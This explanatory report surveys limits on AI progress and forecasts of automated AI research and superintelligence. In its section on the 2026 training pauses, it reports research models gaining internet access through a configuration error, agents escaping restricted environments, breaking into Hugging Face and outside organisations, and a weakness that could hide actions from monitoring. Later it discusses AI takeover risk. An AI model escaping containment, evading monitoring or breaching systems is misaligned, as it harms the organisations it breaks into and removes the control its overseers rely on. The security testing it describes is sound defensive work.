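Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion to build. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites a projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would take it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the data centres, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in a case study of Anthropic that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate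 obstacle.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep pre-training compute growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. Better software could prevent the slowdown by making AI worth more to customers, so the limit depends on revenue as much as on costs.

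*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. In its model, better methods also depend on compute, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, they would double every seven months if compute grew only 2.5-fold a year. The model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so it can't be used to judge whether one is possible.

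### How long a training run should last

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer, which can't continue for much longer. A developer who starts a run early has more time to train, but one who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this trade-off into a formula. Suppose the effective compute available per day to a newly started run grows at a continuous rate g. For a fixed finishing date, a run of length L collects an amount proportional to

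L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run, L, is 1/g, where g is the combined exponential growth rate of methods and computing power per dollar. If methods improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as 2029. Run lengths have been growing 1.4-fold a year. If they stop growing at the limit, training compute at the largest site will grow 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster or combine sites.

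Faster research makes the best training run shorter, because a long run would soon be using outdated methods. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best run length, L, would be only 4.6 months.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests this model against past runs. It also includes a defence of the original argument. According to this defence, developers do mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but a limit of about a year should still hold while chips and methods keep improving at recent rates.

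### How many generations fit into a year

Suppose a company takes three months to train a model, and its researchers then need three months to study the result and design the next one. The company produces two generations a year. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a cycle takes 3.3 months and the company produces 3.6 generations a year. Even if the research takes no time, the company can't produce more than four.

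Three-month training runs limit how often a better model can help design its successor, but not how much each generation improves. Four generations in a year that each increase effective compute tenfold would increase it 10,000-fold in total. If developers use a threefold gain in training efficiency to train the same model in one month, the limit rises to 12 generations a year. They can also improve an existing model with RL between large pre-training runs, or start one run before the last has finished, though the new run then can't benefit from everything they would have learned from the old one.

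Experiments have the same problem when each depends on the result of the one before. Ten such experiments that take three days each need 30 days, however many researchers there are. A company with enough chips could instead run every experiment it might need at the same time. If each experiment has two possible results, that means running 1,023 experiments instead of 10, so finishing in three days instead of 30 would take about 100 times as much compute. Good judgement about which results are likely would reduce the number of experiments, which is one way labour might replace experiment compute.

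### Communication delay between chips

Adding chips shortens a training run only while the chips can exchange results fast enough. A language model processes text in layers, one after another, and chips that share a layer must combine their results before continuing. Epoch AI estimates that each step takes at least 14 microseconds within a group of eight chips. A layer needs four steps in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which take at least about 110 microseconds. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 11 milliseconds for each batch of text, even with unlimited chips.

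Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but extra text adds little to what the model learns once a batch passes a certain size. Assuming batches of 60 million tokens and a run of up to nine months, Epoch AI found a ceiling of about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a very large cluster. That is 35 times the compute projected for a run in 2030, so delay is not an obstacle to long runs.

Communication delay could become a limit if developers try to train much faster. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about how models grow, with the batch size fixed, the ceiling on training compute is proportional to the length of the run to the power 1.5. Shortening a run from nine months to one lowers the ceiling by a factor of 27, to about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For a ten-day run, it is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 projection. A company that wanted 36 generations a year would have to accept smaller runs or find a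 way around the delay. Fewer layers, larger batches and better communication software could all help. For Llama 3.1, Meta modified the standard communication software and claims to have saved tens of microseconds.

Distance between data centres adds little delay to training. Synchronising American data centres around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would take about 110 milliseconds per update, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. Sending the data for an update to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds with one of today's switches, but companies can shorten this by adding switches and fibre, which cost much less than the chips.

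### The supply of data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens could train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers will reach that point in late 2028. A developer who uses 100 tokens per parameter, so that the model costs less to run, would run out of text at a fifth of the compute, about a year earlier.

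These dates are uncertain because filtering for quality can remove more than 80% of the text, while training on the same text several times makes it last longer. Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, if 22 tokens are enough for one picture or one second of video. But there is little research on whether training on video makes a model better at text tasks.

Developers can also have models write new training data. Suppose a model with N parameters writes the text for a successor that will use ten times as much training compute. The successor has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N, operations per token. Writing a token normally takes 2N operations. Epoch AI assumes that the older model can match the quality its successor needs by reasoning step by step, which raises this tenfold to 20N. Writing the text therefore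 takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute doubles.

Compute that grows fivefold a year can cover a doubling in the amount needed. Training on model-generated text depends on being able to separate good text from bad, which is easiest in mathematics and programming. Models that learn from too much of their own unchecked text may stagnate or get worse. Epoch AI left model-generated text out of its estimates, which were therefore conservative for the subjects in which AI has since improved fastest.

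### The weak signal in reinforcement learning

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model can get at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, of information from each token in pre-training. A trained model gets much less, because it already predicts most of the text well and some of the rest is unpredictable. For Chinchilla, the gap of 0.25 nats between its loss and the minimum is about 0.4 bits per token.

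In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any feedback at all. If it passes with probability p, the score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10%, it provides 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. Developers therefore get the most from tasks of medium difficulty, and have to keep replacing them as the model improves.

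Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers reinforcement learning on the long tasks that companies now want models to do. One attempt can take more than a million tokens but yields at most one bit of information. The model then gets less than one bit per million tokens, or about a millionth as much information per FLOP as in pre-training. Ord advises caution in drawing conclusions from this.

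RL has in fact kept producing large gains. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes initial agreement with Ord's reasoning and then puzzlement at these gains. A likely explanation is that some bits are far more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from web text concerns names, dates and habits of style. With RL, it may learn from one bit which of two ways of working leads to correct programs, and it can use that in every later task. Choosing the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes only ten bits. Discovering an approach it has never tried is much harder, because it gets no useful signal until it first succeeds.

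Denser feedback raises the one-bit limit. If a program reports separately on 20 tests, each attempt can provide up to 20 bits. If a stronger model comments on every token, the information grows with the length of the answer. But the scores for each step also have to be accurate, because a model can learn to produce steps that score well and still fail at the task.

Longer tasks also take more time and compute per attempt. Goedecke discusses why this hasn't visibly slowed AI progress in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress*. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that companies are making up for models' weak ability to learn on the job by building practice environments for one skill after another, such as using a web browser or Excel. If so, progress could stay fast on tasks that many customers share and be much slower on work specific to one laboratory or company. The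 post, now nearly a year old, also notes that RL had no well-fitted public trend like the one for pre-training.

Feedback is slowest when a task needs a test in the real world, such as growing a crop or manufacturing a new chip. Suppose each test takes a month. A company that runs 10,000 tests at once can collect up to 10,000 bits a month, but the model can act on the results only 12 times a year. An accurate simulation would remove the wait, but someone has to run enough real tests to know it is accurate. In AI research, full-scale training runs are a similarly slow test.

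### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, companies also stopped training even though they had the chips and power to continue. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

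OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

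OpenAI had already paused once that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped RL training of models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It described these measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

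OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year. At the recent rate of 14 to 15 ECI points a year, the loss would have been about one point even if all progress had stopped during them. The real loss was probably smaller, because researchers could still analyse results and plan experiments.

Regular pauses would matter more. If a company needed 11 days of security work before every three-month run, its limit would fall from four generations a year to about 3.6. Restrictions that remain after a pause could also slow research, since agents without internet access can use only the papers and programs that someone has provided in advance. Better containment software would reduce these delays, but more capable agents will probably find flaws that earlier ones missed.

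## Simulations, forecasts and expert surveys

To get a speed or a date from a growth model, forecasters have to choose values for quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the returns to research and how much software can still improve. Some give each quantity a range and simulate many possible futures. Others extend a recent trend or state a probability.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

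In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company hands all its AI research to AI. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and only software improves.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate the immediate jump in the pace of software progress. Five AI researchers surveyed thought such systems would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of past progress, so they convert that average to about 10 times for software alone. Their growth equation gives 15 times, with a 2.8-fold speedup from having 30 times as many researchers and a 5.5-fold speedup from researchers thinking 30 times as fast. The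 second speedup is larger because faster thinking doesn't add duplicated work. Other methods gave 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The assumed range for r, the returns to research, is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Under these assumptions, progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. A separate input, with a median of 0.3, sets how much extra parallel labour helps.

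The most speculative input is how far software efficiency can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a human brain uses by adulthood. They then estimate how far learning could improve on the brain. By Chinchilla's ratio, for example, a brain with 10¹⁴ connections gets far too little data in a lifetime, which might leave room for a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material could add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying all seven of their factors gives 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. They thought the top of this range was too high and cut it to 10¹⁰. Together with the gap between AI and the brain, that leaves room for a gain of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count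 this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

Each run of the simulation draws a value for every input and steps through one doubling of software at a time. Software had been doubling every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is the input for parallel labour. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. With all inputs at their medians, the doublings get faster until each takes under nine days, then slow down again after about the 15th. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year. At the old pace, eight doublings went with one year of overall progress, so this is worth about 4.4 years.

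Across all the runs, the chance of more than three years of progress within one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten is about 20%. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT's first model and o3. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the result. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also uses higher values for r and the distance to the ceiling.

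### What drives the result

The same formula can be run with one input at either end of its range and the others at their medians.

| Input | Range | Progress in the first year, lowest value | Progress in the first year, highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 year | 11 years (the ceiling) |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
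| Benefit of parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The returns to research matter most, followed by the initial speed-up. The ceiling has little effect on a typical run but limits the most extreme ones.

Yet the two headline probabilities would be almost the same without any feedback loop. Since software supplied half of past progress, fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up would give these speed-ups a 60% and a 17% chance. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, because runs that accelerate roughly cancel out runs that slow down. Feedback matters much more for short bursts. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months, compared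 with 21% at a constant pace.

The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which rests on a few small surveys and a formula. The formula assumes that labour can always substitute for compute. If the elasticity of substitution were the one from American manufacturing and the two inputs had equal weights, even 1,000 times the labour would produce less than the sixfold speed-up needed. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

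### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the scenario.

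The group has since built a model that estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. It originally based the estimate on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge two large weaknesses in that approach: nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. In August, the group added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. For uplift, it measures how quickly the productivity multiplier minus 1 doubles, so going from 1.5 to 2 times as productive is one doubling and going from 2 to 3 is another.

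*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's November figures for Anthropic into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%.

The forecasters now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They count it as having arrived once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

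| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
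| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | median of February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and is probably the least reliable. If fewer than 4% of the runs match what happened, either the world followed an unlikely path or the model is wrong, and discarding the other runs can't fix a wrong model. In most of the remaining runs, AI's research taste also already matches a typical human researcher's. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the runs show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

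On simple assumptions, Cotra estimates that researchers must work about 4 to 9 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Faster progress also makes improvements harder to find sooner, so this speedup, or uplift, must keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that uplift is now about tenfold. If the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her reasoning, uplift would have to keep growing for that to happen, because uplift that stayed at tenfold would not even keep progress at twice its old speed.

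### Christiano's predictions

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI's usefulness should rise fairly smoothly, now expects very rapid progress. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In lectures in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He put the risk at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes it is much lower in practice.

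*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is an estimate of AI's capability, not of the chance that it takes over.

Christiano's main argument for a sudden speed-up is an analogy with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he claims that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but notes that AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. He also sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four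 years.

The analogy shows that AI can go from minor help to most of the output in a research field within months. Its weakness is that a computer can easily check a formal proof, while much AI research depends on judgement that agents lacked in the tests on unpublished research questions. Christiano himself says that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports a particular probability, and that any number is a subjective opinion.

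### Forecasts of slower progress

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nothing slows development. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. The ECI kept rising at a steady rate through September 2026, but neither forecast has failed yet because a slowdown could still come in 2027.

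In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper on the pace of AI progress. The magazine Exame reports that, according to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Extrapolating from METR's tasks gives a similar date. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on them was about four hours in April 2026, and doubling every four months would bring it to two months of full-time work around June 2028. At the same growth rate, Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI would reach two months only in about early 2030. Naam also finds that the gap between real work and the *AI 2027* forecast is widening.

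Surveys of larger groups give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AI would count as AGI only if it was better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median forecast was an 80% chance that the panel would agree it had arrived by then, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

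AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the survey's median dates as 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether AI Impacts asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given likelihood.

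Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a much wider range of dates than his co-authors. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of his biggest uncertainties, because nobody knows what happens when researchers have far more AI talent than compute. He forecasts adoption separately, giving only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

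| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi, reporting Christiano | superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without any slowing |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI that can do research projects lasting months | mid-2028, on some extrapolations |
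| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | AI that can do every task, or every occupation | median of 2047, or 2116 |

Some of these forecasts could be true at the same time. A company might automate its own research in 2027 and still need many years to match top professionals in every field, for instance because the work needs real-world feedback. But most people who expect automated research soon also expect the remaining abilities to follow quickly, so different definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

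### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo's reputation rests mostly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post that predates ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten judges it largely accurate up to early 2025. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than he had predicted. The flood of AI propaganda he expected didn't appear. The record is impressive, but the reviewer was working with Kokotajlo at the time. People also remember this forecast because it did well, so it is weak evidence of how detailed forecasts usually fare.

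*AI 2027* initially predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), the forecasters compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, which would delay the automation of coding to 2028. By November, the same group considered AI's effect on research to be five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

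The group's dates have also moved back and forth. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A three-year change in response to one report suggests that the earlier date was not very firm.

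Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research underestimated AI progress. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, he lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, writing in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that most paths to it would need a trend-breaking breakthrough. thezvi reports that he expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt writes that he had expected time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem about 20 times as long.

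Within weeks of making her January 2026 forecasts, Cotra considered her predictions for software engineering much too conservative. Her forecast for the ECI, a broad capability index, was close. She predicted a top score of 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", can soon be checked. Greenblatt called it very unlikely in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Large surveys have underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

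Forecasters have most often underestimated progress on tasks with clear scores, but have more often predicted AI's effects on the wider world too early than too late. Someone who corrects for these errors should expect test scores to rise faster than the median expert predicts, but shouldn't assume that research or the economy will change as quickly.

### Agreement based on the same evidence

Judgement is useful where data are lacking. A person who has watched researchers use agents may notice a change before it appears in an index, and can combine evidence that can't be measured on a common scale. Christiano's comparison with mathematics is an example, since no trend line for AI research could have included it.

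Forecasts that share evidence can't independently confirm one another. At least four of the AI Futures Project's methods use figures from inside Anthropic, and METR's report was the group's biggest single reason for changing its predicted dates. Cotra's extrapolation starts from the same report. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all these forecasts are too early.

The forecasters also know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of nonprofits and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Cotra's article before she published it, and Greenblatt helped with its modelling. Such reviews catch mistakes but also spread assumptions. Members of a large survey panel are more independent, though many have probably spent much less time on the question.

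Evidence from a second company would therefore be more useful than another forecast based on Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published research later in November with richer data than METR could release. Using a similar index, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly, even though many employees were each using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.
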